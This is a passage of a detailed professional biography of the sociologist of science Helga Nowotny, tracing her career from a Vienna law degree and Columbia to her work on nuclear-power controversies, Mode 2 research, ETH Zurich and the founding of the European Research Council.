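# Helga Nowotny: a professional biography, from Vienna and Columbia to ETH Zurich, the European Research Council and writing on AI

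## From a law degree to a professorship in Vienna, 1937 to 1996

Helga Nowotny (born in Vienna on 9 August 1937) is an Austrian sociologist of science. She is professor emerita of science and technology studies at ETH Zurich, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology. She is also a founding member and former president of the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of fundamental research. In the 2020s she has written about artificial intelligence, particularly algorithms that predict what people will do.

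Science and technology studies, or STS, examines how scientific knowledge and technology are produced and how they and society shape each other. It grew partly out of an older sociology of science, led by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, who studied the social structures that hold science together but not the content of scientific knowledge. In Nowotny and Esposito (2022), *Helga Nowotny in Conversation with Elena Esposito*, Nowotny dates the break to *Laboratory Life*, in which Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar drew on fieldwork at the Salk Institute in California to describe how scientists there constructed facts. After that, sociologists felt free to study what had been off limits, and many natural scientists took it as a provocation. Nowotny trained in the older sociology of science but spent most of her career in STS. She still thinks the two fields need each other, because sociologists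 have yet to accept how far science and technology shape the future, while STS scholars sometimes get lost in small-scale studies and their own vocabulary.

Her career also depended on the Habilitation, a qualification above the doctorate that Austria and Germany traditionally require for a full professorship. A candidate submits research to a university faculty and, if a committee approves it, gains the right to teach there.

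The posts and dates of her early career are easy to check against printed CVs, chiefly Complexity Science Hub's *Helga Nowotny* (2022), from a Vienna research institute that she advises, and Academia Europaea's *Helga Nowotny*, from a European academy of which she is a member. The motives and anecdotes come almost entirely from Nowotny's own recollection, in the conversation with the sociologist Elena Esposito and in an earlier interview with the political scientist Pieter Leroy, published as Nowotny and Leroy (2009), *Helga Nowotny*. She was looking back over thirty to sixty years, and nobody from the faculties that kept her waiting gives their side.

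### Law, and experts in court

Just after the Second World War, the young Nowotny spent time in the far west of Austria, near the Swiss border, where people spoke a dialect she did not know. She adjusted to it and wondered how she had done so. She told the Chinese University of Hong Kong's newsletter, in *Embracing a world of uncertainty*, that this was the first time she was curious about something she could observe in herself but not understand. A fellowship then took her to Wisconsin, where she earned a high school diploma in 1954. She passed the Austrian school-leaving examination with honours in 1955 and received her doctorate in law from the University of Vienna in 1959.

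Her first job was as an assistant professor at the university's Institute of Criminology. In an interview with the University of Leuven, she said that her application met opposition because she was a woman, and that she and the professor who was hiring agreed that a more capable man could have the post if one applied. The condition asked only that the better candidate win, but a man would probably not have faced it. She got the job and was soon lecturing, still very young, to classes made up overwhelmingly of men.

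The institute produced much technical and scientific expertise for the courts. Nowotny told Leroy that she began to ask how the experts who testified influenced the sentence, how they had acquired their expertise, and what biases had entered the process. These are questions in the sociology of science, though she did not yet know that the field existed. She had, in her words, "many questions and very few answers". VIAF's *Nowotny, Helga, 1937-*, an entry in an international library catalogue, also lists a more conventional legal work from this period, an English volume on the Austrian penal act as amended to 1965.

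The biographical box printed with the Leroy interview lists her at the institute from 1960 to 1965, while the Complexity Science Hub and Academia Europaea both give 1964 as the year she left. Either date is compatible with her move to New York in 1965.

### Columbia

Nowotny went to New York because her husband was going. As a penal lawyer from Vienna, she had little to offer there, and the job most like her old one was in Philadelphia, too far to commute. So, as she told Esposito, she decided from one day to the next to study sociology at Columbia University.

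In the 2009 interview, Nowotny explained her turn to sociology mainly by the questions about court experts she had brought from Vienna, and in the 2022 interview she stressed the accident of the move. Both accounts can be true, since the questions explain why sociology appealed to her, but without the move she might well have kept asking them as a criminologist. She calls her biography "nonlinear" and says she did not plan it.

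The day after making up her mind, Nowotny went to see Paul Lazarsfeld, who had also grown up in Vienna. Sills (1987) recounts in *Paul F. Lazarsfeld* that he came to the United States on a Rockefeller fellowship in 1933, stayed on, and was a professor of sociology at Columbia for three decades. Nowotny wanted to learn empirical methods from him, and she did. She also found out that methods are only tools, which have to fit the right kind of question, and that her interest was in the questions.

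Merton, the department's other major figure, introduced her to the sociology of science, a field where her worries about expert witnesses fit. He had also coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a prediction that comes true because people act on it. Nowotny returned to the idea half a century later when she wrote about predictive algorithms.

Her thesis, with Lazarsfeld, was on macrosociology, the study of whole societies and their large structures, and on its methods. Soon afterwards she published an article on a closely related subject, *The use of typological procedures in qualitative macrosociological studies* (1971). A typological procedure sorts cases into types so that a researcher can compare them, which is useful when the cases are entire societies and there are too few for statistics. She was some way into her thirties before she worked in earnest on science and experts,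 the subject that made her reputation.

Nowotny defended her thesis in Lazarsfeld's living room, because protesting students had occupied the university building. She does not say when this was. The best-known occupation at Columbia was in the spring of 1968, and all the CVs date the degree to 1969.

### Back to Vienna by way of Cambridge

From 1969 to 1972 Nowotny headed the sociology department at the Institute for Advanced Studies in Vienna. The institute was another link to Lazarsfeld, who had founded it with the economist Oskar Morgenstern to bring high-level quantitative social science to Austria. Because it was a postgraduate institution outside the university, running a department there gave her no university standing.

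Nowotny then held a research fellowship at King's College, Cambridge. Her CVs date it to 1972–1973 and she speaks of a sabbatical year, but a chapter heading in her German memoir, *Zukunft braucht Weisheit* (2026), describes it as half a year of "wild thinking". The sociologist Anthony Giddens asked her to tutor on a course called "Science, Knowledge and Belief". Merton had taught her the sociology of science as a study of institutions, and the Cambridge course added anthropology, which studies what people believe and why. She credits the course with helping to anchor her in what would become STS. In Cambridge she also began the reading about time that led to her book *Eigenzeit*.

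Back in Vienna, she became founding director of a research centre affiliated with the United Nations, which she ran from 1974 to 1987. It appears in the CVs only as the "European Center" or "European Centre". Reading Length's *Helga Nowotny*, a listing of her books, gives the fuller name European Centre for Social Welfare Training and Research with a 1985 publication. This is consistent with the shorter "European Center for Social Welfare" that she used in Berlin. Some of the titles listed under her name in VIAF reflect the centre's work, including a meeting in Vienna in November 1974 on gaps in training for welfare jobs in Austria, and another at Strobl a year later on how social workers and public health staff carry out programmes together.

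This was respectable policy work among international officials, but it was far from the sociology of science. She did that in her "spare" time, writing about scientific controversies, including Austria's over nuclear power. She calls this a "double life" and says she became a self-taught expert in time management. STS was still so small that she could name its centres from memory: Edinburgh, London, Paris, Bielefeld and Harvard. At some point she had to choose between keeping up her American contacts and concentrating on Europe, and she chose Europe.

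### Two Habilitations

By the mid-1970s Nowotny had doctorates from Vienna and Columbia and had spent several years as an assistant professor at the University of Vienna. She still could not apply for a professorship in Austria or Germany because she had no Habilitation.

The usual way to get a professorship was to stay in one place. As Nowotny describes her male colleagues' careers, a young man started out working with his professor, often personally dependent on him, rose one step at a time, and ended as a professor for life. She had left that path when she went to New York, and her Columbia degree did not return her to it, because it was a second doctorate rather than a higher qualification. She did not expect to get a professorship on intellectual merit, and she did not feel willing to make the compromises that might have got her one another way.

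She went instead to Bielefeld, one of West Germany's young "reform universities", which she found open and friendly. She was a guest professor in its Faculty of Sociology in 1978 and 1979, and the faculty granted her the Habilitation in 1980. Peter Weingart, a sociologist of science, was her main sponsor. The committee also included Everett Mendelsohn of Harvard and Niklas Luhmann, the best-known social theorist in Germany at the time. Luhmann was very supportive, and Nowotny suspects it helped that he knew she had studied law. The qualification required her to teach in Bielefeld, so she commuted from Vienna by night train for a couple of years.

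In Bielefeld, Nowotny also became friends with Norbert Elias, the German-born sociologist who wrote *The Civilizing Process*. Both lodged at the university's Center for Interdisciplinary Research. Elias was old and lived alone, and Nowotny had a car, so she offered to do his weekend shopping. After some hesitation he gave her a list, and soon he was inviting her on his daily afternoon walk in the forest behind the building. Nowotny says that she never had a role model, but that Elias came closest. She admired how he kept a humane outlook after living through exile as a Jewish refugee, and how he went on asking how people learn to live together while recognizing that they could slide back into barbarism. She also mentions that he was 57 when he got his first secure academic post, which probably stayed with her because she was past forty at the time and had no university post.

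Austria did not recognise the Bielefeld Habilitation, and the university in Vienna remained as closed to her as before.

In 1981 the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, a newly founded institute for advanced study, invited her to be a fellow in its first year. The invitation surprised her, and she learned only later that the institute had first asked Elias, who declined and suggested her. Before leaving for Berlin, she applied to the University of Vienna for a second Habilitation, sending the same material that Bielefeld had accepted. The application needed 990 schillings' worth of revenue stamps, which only tobacconists sold, and she had to go to several because none had enough. The university granted the Habilitation in 1982, while she was away.

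The research was the same both times, so its quality cannot account for the difference. Nowotny offers no explanation. The Berlin fellowship may have made her harder to turn down. The obstacle may also have been largely procedural, with the faculty unwilling to adopt another university's verdict but willing to reach the same one itself. In that case her chances had been better than they appeared, though nobody seems to have told her so.

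### "How male is science?"

Nowotny's year in Berlin (1981 to 1982) was an honour and, in one respect, a shock. She was one of only two women among the fellows, many of whom were scholars of German literature. When the other woman, a literary scholar from Israel, announced that she was pregnant, Nowotny listened to their colleagues debate whether a pregnant woman could be a fellow.

Nowotny dropped the subject she had planned for her fellow's lecture and spoke instead on "Wie männlich ist die Wissenschaft? Eine wissenschaftssoziologische Untersuchung" ("How male is science? A study in the sociology of science"). The Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's page on her, *Helga Nowotny*, dates the lecture to 21 April 1982. It was open to the public. Most of the men in the audience kept quiet, which she attributed to prudence or indifference, and feminists harshly criticized those who did speak. The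 other fellows thought the topic was unscientific and no concern of theirs.

That last judgement is odd, because the sociology of science studies who does science and under what conditions. Karin Hausen, a historian, took a different view and approached Nowotny about organising a conference. They invited women from a range of disciplines, and four or five men sympathetic to feminism to comment on the women's papers. During the week, two of the men separately told Nowotny that they had only now understood what it was like to be in the minority, as women constantly are at conferences. They said they could analyse the experience but not cope with it, and that they were going to leave.

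The conference became a book, *Wie männlich ist die Wissenschaft?*, which Hausen and Nowotny edited and Suhrkamp published in 1986. (The Complexity Science Hub CV gives the date as 1982, the year of the lecture.) Nowotny returned to the subject much later at the European Research Council, where she and her colleagues looked for bias in the panels that judged applications.

### The Vienna chair

Nowotny's second Habilitation, unlike her first, led to a professorship at the University of Vienna. She was an associate professor there from 1982 to 1987 and continued to direct the European Centre throughout. In 1987 the university made her a full professor and head of its new Institute for Theory and Social Studies of Science. She turned fifty that year, 28 years after her law doctorate and 18 years after Columbia.

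She sees some benefit in the delay. Most of her male colleagues had careers that were, she told Esposito, "smooth, predictable, and often rather narrow", and she thinks her own was more interesting and left her more independent. She also says that the independence had drawbacks. This kind of evidence leaves out the women who gave up their careers, because a woman who gave up in 1975 would not later have been interviewed as a former president of the European Research Council.

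While she held the Vienna chair, Nowotny was also a visiting professor at the Science Center for Social Sciences in Berlin (1989) and at the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales in Paris (1990 and 1992). From 1992 she was a permanent fellow of the Collegium Budapest, another institute for advanced study. In these years she published *Eigenzeit* and, with co-authors, the book that introduced "Mode 2", a name for research organised around practical problems and across disciplines. According to the CVs, the Vienna professorship ended in 1996, when ETH Zurich appointed her. The two posts may have overlapped, since the biographical note to *Hybride Wissenschaften*, an interview in German (Nowotny and Müller), lists her as professor in both cities at once.

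## Research on experts, time and knowledge, and the ETH Zurich years

In the 1970s Nowotny began to research her old questions about expert witnesses. Her first article on scientific controversies, in 1973, was purely theoretical. Three years later she had a real controversy to study, when the Austrian government tried to win public support for nuclear power.

### Austria argues about a reactor

Austria's first nuclear power station was then under construction at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream of Vienna. Nowotny had already studied the nuclear debate in *Social Aspects of the Nuclear Power Controversy* (1976), which came out of a project on how societies judge which risks are acceptable, run jointly by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. She looked at why supporters and opponents of nuclear energy could not settle their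 arguments, and left the arguments themselves aside. She compared the debate to a trick picture that shows either a girl or an old woman, though a society that has to decide about a reactor cannot switch back and forth between the two views as a brain can with the picture.

Scientists normally disagree under shared rules about what counts as evidence, where to publish and how to argue, and these rules limit how much is in doubt. Nowotny thought the nuclear dispute had moved outside these rules. People were unsure both what the situation was and what to do about it, so the argument spread to subjects that originally had nothing to do with it. Meanwhile, the critics built up a body of "counter-expertise".

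She wrote this in April 1976. A physicist friend then told her that a ministry was about to launch an information campaign on nuclear energy, and she saw a chance to study a big controversy while it was happening. The official in charge was open-minded enough to let her in. She told Leroy that she had access to all the available data and experts, and received much background information. She took her motto, "involvement and detachment", from Norbert Elias.

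The campaign went badly. Florian Bayer explains in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* that the government assumed people opposed nuclear power because they knew too little about it, so it arranged public debates in the provincial capitals in the autumn of 1976 and the spring of 1977. Opponents filled the halls. Kubalek (2010), in *Das sicherste Kernkraftwerk der Welt*, describes the first evening, at Vienna's Technical University, where the physicist Edward Teller told the audience that ladders were far more dangerous than nuclear power stations. Each debate covered a single topic, which suited the specialists but frustrated people who wanted to understand the whole problem. The organisers eventually cancelled the closing rally. In surveys that Kubalek cites, the share of Austrians who thought nuclear plants were more dangerous than other power stations rose from 55% in May 1975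 to 64% after the campaign. The campaign may not have caused the rise, since the anti-nuclear movement was growing in those years anyway.

The organisers had wanted equal numbers of experts for and against nuclear power but could not find enough opponents. Nowotny attributed this to "an historical legacy" and to the institutions in which scientists worked. The history of the Austrian programme makes that plausible. According to Bayer, in the 1950s Austria set up a company to study atomic energy, followed by a research centre at Seibersdorf and several research reactors. Kubalek reports that the health ministry had too few qualified people to check the plans for Zwentendorf, so it borrowed university professors and Seibersdorf staff. Most Austrians who understood reactors in detail had probably learned about them in an institution that was helping to introduce nuclear power.

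Another possible explanation is that most people who understood reactors found the evidence reassuring. We can't tell from a shortage of dissenters which explanation is right, and on some questions a panel with equal numbers from each side would mislead the audience. But the critics were not simply ignorant of the science. In *Scientific purity and nuclear danger* (1977), Nowotny pointed out that the scientists' own disputes indicated real theoretical uncertainty and a lack of reliable data.

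Many prominent critics of nuclear power came from other fields, among them the geologist Alexander Tollmann and the Nobel laureate Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour. The experts were soon arguing about who counted as an expert and where scientific questions ended and political ones began. Nowotny described this in *Kernenergie* (1979), her book on the conflict, and thought that it made scientific statements no longer seem beyond challenge.

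Nowotny told Leroy that science depends on criticism, but that scientists are under pressure to agree and end the argument, so it matters a great deal how long they keep dissent open. She wanted more "competent rebels", people who know a field well and still disagree with its dominant view, and a scientific community that welcomes them. She also wanted institutions to behave this way, which she thought much harder, and she admitted that she did not know what makes an institution able to examine itself.

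Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Social Democrats could not get the opposition to share responsibility for starting the reactor, and in 1978 he put the question to a referendum. Polls had suggested a clear yes, but on 5 November 50.5% voted no, a margin of about 30,000 votes on a turnout of 64.1%. Parliament unanimously banned nuclear power that December, and the finished plant never opened.

Nowotny regards the dispute as one of the few times people could choose what kind of society to live in, and as a forerunner of later demands for public participation. Bayer gives the protesters less credit. He thinks the conservative People's Party probably decided the result by not asking its supporters to vote yes, since many voters in its strongholds stayed home. He also shows that politicians kept looking for ways to reopen the question until the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. The two views are compatible,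 because the protesters had made the issue prominent enough for the parties to fight over it.

### What counts as a risk

At the start of the nuclear debate, experts defined risk as the amount of damage multiplied by how often it occurs:

risk = damage × frequency

If a reactor accident would kill 10,000 people and happens once in 10,000 years, the risk is one death a year, the same as at a road junction where one person dies every year. Teller used the same reasoning when he claimed that ladders had killed plenty of people but nuclear power stations had killed nobody.

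The formula left out most of what worried many people in the halls. It did not account for whether people had chosen the danger or had it imposed on them, who gained from it, or whether a community could recover from losing everything at once. Nowotny told Leroy that a long series of conflicts and discussions between experts and lay people ended with the recognition that risk has several dimensions, including social ones. She thinks societies learn this sort of thing either from disasters or from major confrontations.

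The preface to Nowotny's 1976 paper shows that, months before the Austrian debates began, the project she was working for already counted people's perception of a danger, and its psychological and social effects, as part of risk assessment. Researchers had probably started to widen the definition before the public conflict, perhaps because of earlier protests elsewhere. The conflict then made it much harder for officials to keep using the narrow definition.

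Nowotny also concluded more generally that experts always claim more than their professional competence can support, though she was not accusing them of dishonesty. Policy-makers have to act in a particular place, under particular constraints and usually in a hurry. An expert who stays strictly within a discipline can offer them only abstract guidelines, which are useless to them, so anyone who gives useful advice has to go further. Nowotny developed this argument in a 2000 article on what she called "transgressive competence".

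"Always" seems too strong. An engineer who says what pressure a valve can withstand gives expert advice within her competence. The claim is much more convincing for questions that no single discipline covers, such as whether to open a power station.

If Nowotny is right, officials can standardise the procedures for obtaining expert advice but not its content. She warns that procedures only protect against undue influence and do not produce the answer. She also described a dilemma from her own experience: an adviser who thinks too much like the decision-makers tells them nothing new, and one who shares too few of their aims becomes irrelevant.

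### *Eigenzeit*

During her fellowship in Cambridge, Nowotny had almost no duties and started to wonder why she suddenly had so much time and what that meant. The head of King's College, the anthropologist Edmund Leach, let her use his private library. She then came across the International Society for the Study of Time, which was planning a conference in Japan that summer. As she told Esposito, she had little money, so she and a friend crossed Siberia by train and took an East German cargo ship from Vladivostok to Osaka. She made the last corrections to her lecture on the captain's typewriter.

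The lecture was about social time, the ways in which groups divide, measure and coordinate their time. How a society measures time depends on how it is organised, but the measuring also changes the organisation. The mechanical clock is the clearest example. During industrialisation, clock time came to structure work, schooling and pensions, and so the course of a whole life. Countries that had no clocks, or used them for other purposes, had to adapt to the Western system.

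*Eigenzeit* (1989), published in English as *Time: The Modern and Postmodern Experience*, is about how time imposed by society affects individuals. In physics, the German word means "proper time", the time shown by a clock that travels with the observer. Nowotny uses it for the time that a person can claim and control against the time that society imposes. An hour is equally long for a factory owner and a worker, but the owner decides what the worker does with it. Control over time is therefore a matter of power, which Nowotny discusses as "chronopolitics", and it differs between men and women.

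The book also introduced the "extended present", Nowotny's argument that the boundary between present and future was shifting and the future was moving into the present. In the older modern view, the future was an open space where people could put their hopes and the problems they preferred to leave for later. Technology contributes to the shift because it has such long-lasting consequences and also gives people better means of looking ahead. A decision to run a nuclear reactor today, for example, creates waste that will affect people thousands of years from now. Nowotny had already compared the time perspectives of the two sides in the nuclear debate in her 1976 paper, and decades later she extended the argument to digital technology.

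It is hard to say what observation would count against the idea of the extended present, and readers have mostly judged it by whether it matches their own experience, which for many it does. The book was a success in the German-speaking world, and Nowotny still meets people who tell her what it meant to them. She says it has a personal subtext about her own use of time. She was still director of the European Centre and had only five weeks to finish the book, at a Rockefeller Foundation residence in Bellagio, Italy. She knew that if she failed, it would have to wait for years.

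### Mode 2 and its critics

*The New Production of Knowledge* (1994), Nowotny's best-known work, began when a Swedish research council that wanted to know how science was changing asked Michael Gibbons to set up an international group. Its members were Gibbons, Nowotny, Camille Limoges, Simon Schwartzman, Peter Scott and Martin Trow. They met for two or three days at a time, went home to write, and rewrote one another's drafts.

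They called traditional research within a discipline "Mode 1" and argued that a "Mode 2" was growing up around it. The summary printed with the Leroy interview lists five features:

1. Researchers work in a context of application, and the various interested parties take part from the beginning, including in defining the problem.
2. The work is transdisciplinary: it crosses the boundaries between disciplines and also brings in people from outside science.
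3. The organisation is mixed and temporary. Academics and non-academics work in flat networks that may exist only for one project.
4. The researchers are accountable to the people affected and examine their own assumptions and procedures.
5. Quality control goes beyond peer review. People outside science also have a voice, and they can ask whether the result is useful and will hold up in society.

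In a city that wants cleaner air, a chemist working in Mode 1 might study how ozone forms and publish the result in a chemistry journal, where other chemists judge it. In Mode 2, chemists, doctors, traffic engineers and residents would first have to agree whether the problem is ozone, asthma or cars. They would work on it together for a few years and then disband, and the residents would help judge the work.

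Policy-makers, the book's main intended readers, took up the idea widely. It was also taken up by people in design, architecture, environmental studies and health studies, who felt they were on the margins of the university and recognised their own work in Mode 2. Many of Nowotny's fellow scholars were less impressed.

Historians objected that Mode 2 was not new. Dominique Pestre, a French historian of science, pointed out that states and businesses had been drawing on science for centuries. Peter Weingart, who had sponsored Nowotny's Habilitation in Bielefeld, asked in the title of a 1997 article whether Mode 2 was "old wine in new bottles". Nowotny told Leroy that the group had said clearly that it was not writing a history. That is a weak defence, because calling something new is a claim about the past. The book's claim that Mode 2 was becoming more common is easier to defend, because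 it could be true even if Mode 2 were centuries old. Nowotny cites studies of publications that found more papers with co-authors from different fields and institutions. These support the second and third features, but they do not show that researchers have become more accountable or that outsiders now help to judge quality.

Another complaint was that the book had no theory. Terry Shinn, a sociologist of science, used the phrase "prepackaged thinking" in the title of a critical 2002 article. Leroy reminded Nowotny that she herself had written that the book lacked an adequate social theory. She replied that the group had described it as an essay, and in parts even a manifesto. Her reply is partly fair, but without a theory it is difficult to say why Mode 2 was spreading or what might stop it.

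The most political charge was that Mode 2 helped to justify market-driven research policy. In 2003 Pestre argued for "a more political and social reading" of how knowledge is produced, which would treat the growing role of markets as something people had brought about. Nowotny said that critics who accused her of promoting a neo-liberal agenda were blaming the messenger. But she was also writing a partial manifesto for policy-makers, which made it difficult to be only a messenger. A minister who wanted universities to earn more from industry could quote the first feature and ignore the fourth. Nowotny had published a reply to Pestre in 2000, and their disagreement did not stop them from co-authoring a book on the public nature of science, with others, in 2005.

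Leroy himself thought the contrast too neat, because the two modes can exist side by side. Nowotny did not really dispute this. She said readers select the message they want to hear, and took the reaction as proof that the book mattered for policy. She also said that members of Mode 2 teams later return to their home disciplines, so the disciplines have to survive.

### Socially robust knowledge

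In *Re-Thinking Science* (2001), Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons developed the idea behind the fifth feature. Reliable knowledge stands up to testing by other scientists, and socially robust knowledge also stands up to the concerns and conditions of the people it affects. The wider definition of risk is Nowotny's own example. The book uses the term "agora", after the assembly place of an ancient Greek city, for the public space where this second kind of testing happens.

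Popular approval alone does not make a claim robust. Nowotny insists that without reliable science "we move on quicksand", and she does not want political groups to impose their values on research results. The outside suggestions scientists can take in vary with time and place, and most are rejected in a long process of trial and error. She gives no test for when knowledge is robust enough, so the term is more useful for looking back at a controversy than for settling one.

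Leroy saw a different problem, which was that people find out whether a technology suits them only when they face its consequences, and by then it is too late to reject it in principle. Zwentendorf is an expensive exception, because voters turned down a reactor that was ready to run. He also observed that public consultations had spread across Europe with little visible effect. Nowotny partly agreed. She thought that patients had gained some influence in biomedicine, but that legal and administrative procedures in environmental policy still had no proper way to use the results of public discussions.

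Leroy then pointed out that Britain and France were about to build more reactors with less public debate than before, and called this "no Mode 2 at all". Nowotny predicted in reply that only countries that already used nuclear technology for military purposes would be able to afford to expand civil nuclear power. This turned out to be wrong. South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, has continued to add reactors, and the United Arab Emirates has built its first four.

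### ETH Zurich

Nowotny was professor of philosophy and social studies of science at ETH Zurich from 1996 to 2002. From 1998 she directed the Collegium Helveticum, which ETH had founded a year earlier as a meeting place for natural scientists, engineers and scholars in the humanities and social sciences. She was also the founding director of "Society in Science", a fellowship programme named after the Swiss entrepreneur Branco Weiss, who financed it. The programme supports researchers for several years after their doctorates and encourages them to consider the social side of their work. She ran it until 2004, when she returned to Vienna.

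In Zurich she was surrounded by working scientists and often got them to talk about their problems. She told Esposito that they trusted her to understand, and she learned to ask whether a researcher's goal was feasible and how it fitted in with what others in the field were trying to solve. She also became interested in the tension between cooperation and competition. Scientists need one another's work but compete for reputation, which depends partly on winning grants. This drew her attention to funding agencies.

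Nowotny had learned an earlier lesson at meetings at the Wissenschaftskolleg in Berlin, where natural scientists would say that they were going to know a certain thing in five years. When she asked how they could tell, they explained that they had new instruments, knew what these could deliver, and could estimate how far they would get. She realised that social scientists mostly expect progress to come from new concepts, and that she had underestimated how much natural scientists owe to their equipment.

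Two later books continued these interests. *Insatiable Curiosity* (2008) is about innovation and how societies depend on scientific curiosity but also try to tame it when they cannot know where it will lead. Nowotny wrote *Naked Genes*, which her *Short CV* dates to 2011, with the biologist Giuseppe Testa. It examines how molecular biology is changing ideas of what a human being is, and how societies try to settle the resulting legal and moral questions.

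## Founding and leading the European Research Council

Nowotny had sat on European research committees long before she went to Zurich. In the early years of the Framework Programmes, the European Union's multi-year plans for funding research, she helped award grants in the social and economic sciences. British applicants did remarkably well, partly because they were writing in their native language. Nowotny told Esposito that it also helped that the British members went home after each meeting and explained to their colleagues how the committee worked and what it looked for, while members from other countries mostly kept this to themselves.

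From 1985 to 1992 she chaired the social science committee of the European Science Foundation, an association of national research organisations. She had accepted the post over a meal in Paris without having met the committee's members, who heard about her only shortly before they gathered in Uppsala. That meeting started awkwardly. Before the next one, she asked her assistant to remove the ashtrays and told the smokers they would get a break. As chair, she learned to run meetings and got to know the people in charge of European science and the officials they dealt with in Brussels.

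### The case for a European funder

In June 2001 the European Commission, the EU's executive, created the European Research Advisory Board (EURAB) to advise it on research policy. Nowotny chaired it until early 2006. According to *Research advisory board to underline importance of research to European Convention*, an article from the EU's research news service CORDIS, the European Science Foundation nominated 20 of the 45 members and the employers' federation UNICE nominated another 20. The Commission added five to balance representation among countries.

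Nowotny set two conditions for taking the job. She wanted to choose the board's secretary, because she expected a Commission appointee to write minutes in "Commission speak" that she would have to rewrite. She also wanted the academics and the industrialists to stop meeting separately beforehand and settle their differences in the joint meeting, so that the board could present a single position.

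In November 2002 EURAB recommended creating a European Research Council. *European Research Council* (2002) proposed a funder that would cover every field, including the humanities and social sciences, and let researchers choose their own topics. International peer review would decide who got the money. EURAB ruled out *juste retour*, the principle that each country should get back roughly what it pays in, and insisted on substantial "new" money. Nowotny remembers the sum as at least €1 billion, but the 2002 paper gives no figure, so hers probably comes from later discussions. Philippe Busquin, the research commissioner, told Times Higher Education of a plan to spend €1 billion a year on pure research from 2008.

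EURAB was one of many groups asking for this. Nowotny gives much of the credit to the Nordic countries and to scientists' lobby groups, which organised workshops and conferences on the idea.

The plan faced serious obstacles. Busquin recalled in the ERC newsletter *ideas* (2012) that the EU treaty covered applied research related to companies but did not allow grants to individual researchers or to teams from a single country. By Nowotny's account, Germany and the UK opposed the plan until the end because they doubted that the Commission could run a funder as good as their national ones. A German law professor also argued that the new body would have to accept applications in every official EU language, which would have made it unworkable.

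Not all leading German scientists shared these doubts. Fotis Kafatos, the Greek biologist who became the ERC's first president, named the head of the Max Planck Society among its crucial supporters. In Britain, the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, was decisive. Nowotny says she sent her Scottish vice-president to talk to him before an important conference, where Sainsbury said he had brought a different speech but now thought the ERC should go ahead. Kafatos, in *Science in Parliament* (2007), confirms that Sainsbury supported the ERC against advice, but attributes this to the UK's long-standing belief in funding excellence. The conversation may have mattered less than Nowotny thinks, or it may have reminded Sainsbury of what he already believed.

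### Twenty-two founders and their rules

A committee of five under Lord Patten, the Chancellor of Oxford University, chose the ERC's Scientific Council, the independent researchers who set its strategy. Nowotny remembers about 450 candidates, while Kafatos, writing much closer to the time, gave the figure as about 400. The Commission accepted all 22 of the committee's choices. It published the names on 18 July 2005, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientific Council of the European Research Council announced* (2005). Nowotny, who was still chairing EURAB, was on the list.

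The council first met in October 2005, but the ERC did not legally exist until the Commission established it on 2 February 2007. Some sources therefore date the founding to 2005, although 2007 is correct for the organisation itself. Nowotny was a founding member of the council from 2005 and one of the ERC's two vice-presidents from 2007.

The founders quickly agreed that scientific excellence would be the only criterion. Researchers of any nationality and in any field could apply if they were willing to work in Europe, and they could take the grant elsewhere if their university disappointed them. The ERC called what it funded "frontier research", which Nowotny describes as a code for fundamental research. Schögler (2017), in *The European Research Council*, reviews a history of the ERC by the political scientist Thomas König, who had been Nowotny's adviser there. König regards "frontier research"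 as an ice-breaker that helped supporters get away from older habits of EU research policy such as *juste retour*.

The council also had to divide the money between fields. Nowotny argued for giving 18% to the social sciences and humanities, but she had too few comparable figures from other funders to support this, and the council settled on 15%. Kafatos called that the rough average in research-intensive parts of the world. The three-point difference was worth about €225 million over the seven-year budget of €7.5 billion. The share had risen to 17% by the time of the ERC's summary of its 2014 work programme, and Nowotny said in 2022 that it had reached her original proposal.

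She also recalls an early agreement that two-thirds of the funding should go to younger researchers, but the published plans do not match this. In 2007 Kafatos expected to award about 1,400 Starting Grants, for young researchers, averaging €1.5 million, and about 1,700 Advanced Grants, for established ones, averaging €3 million. Younger researchers would have received less than a third of the money. Their share later grew to just over half of the planned budget for 2013, so Nowotny may be remembering an aim that the council took years to approach.

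### Mode 2 and research without steering

The ERC, which Nowotny was now helping to run, seemed to contradict her best-known book. Mode 2 research, as the book describes it, starts from a practical problem and gives people outside science a say in it, whereas the ERC lets researchers choose their own problems and asks only other researchers to judge the proposals.

She discussed this before the ERC had awarded a single grant, in *Real science is excellent science* (2006), a tribute to the British physicist John Ziman. Ziman thought that tight public budgets since the 1970s had turned academic science into "post-academic science", in which researchers constantly chase grants and have to prove they are useful. He also believed that in Mode 2 "socio-economic power is the final authority". Nowotny rejected that. She and her co-authors had assumed, "perhaps naively", that the core of science would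 survive while its practice changed.

She then asked what Ziman would have made of the ERC. He might have welcomed it as a vindication of academic science, or as a small niche for it. He might also have suspected that it was there to beautify a research system increasingly devoted to usefulness. Nowotny herself thought that curiosity needs an autonomous space, but one that people have to build and maintain through competition and selection. Ziman assumed that academic culture would produce excellent science, while she thought that universities now had to prove it.

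The article is weak where Nowotny writes, without explaining why, that excellent science turns out to be socially robust as well as scientifically robust. In her earlier work, social robustness depended on the people whom research affects, and ERC panels do not consult them.

In 2009 Leroy asked Nowotny who would do the risky research that society needs, on sustainable energy for example, and whether the ERC would steer anyone towards it. She replied that the ERC was trying to fund such innovative work, though its success depended on whether the panels would accept the risk. But she said "there is no steering in basic research". Researchers choose within what she calls a "collective problem space". Nature does not determine which problem a scientist picks, and the choice has little impact unless colleagues and institutions take it up. On this view, officials do not direct ERC grant holders,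 but their field still influences what they work on.

She also told Leroy that she expected an "A league" of research judged narrowly on excellence, with plenty of space for other leagues. This removes most of the contradiction, because a country can pay for both kinds of research. But the ERC's rules left out accountability to the people affected and a say for outsiders in judging quality, which are both features of Mode 2. In those respects, Nowotny helped to make the ERC a Mode 1 institution.

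### The council and the Commission

The Scientific Council decided which grants to offer, how to judge applications and whom to ask for reviews. Commission staff, and from July 2009 an executive agency attached to the Commission, carried out these decisions and handled the money. Nowotny praises the Commission for its courage in leaving the strategy entirely to scientists. But the staff had to follow Commission rules designed for other purposes.

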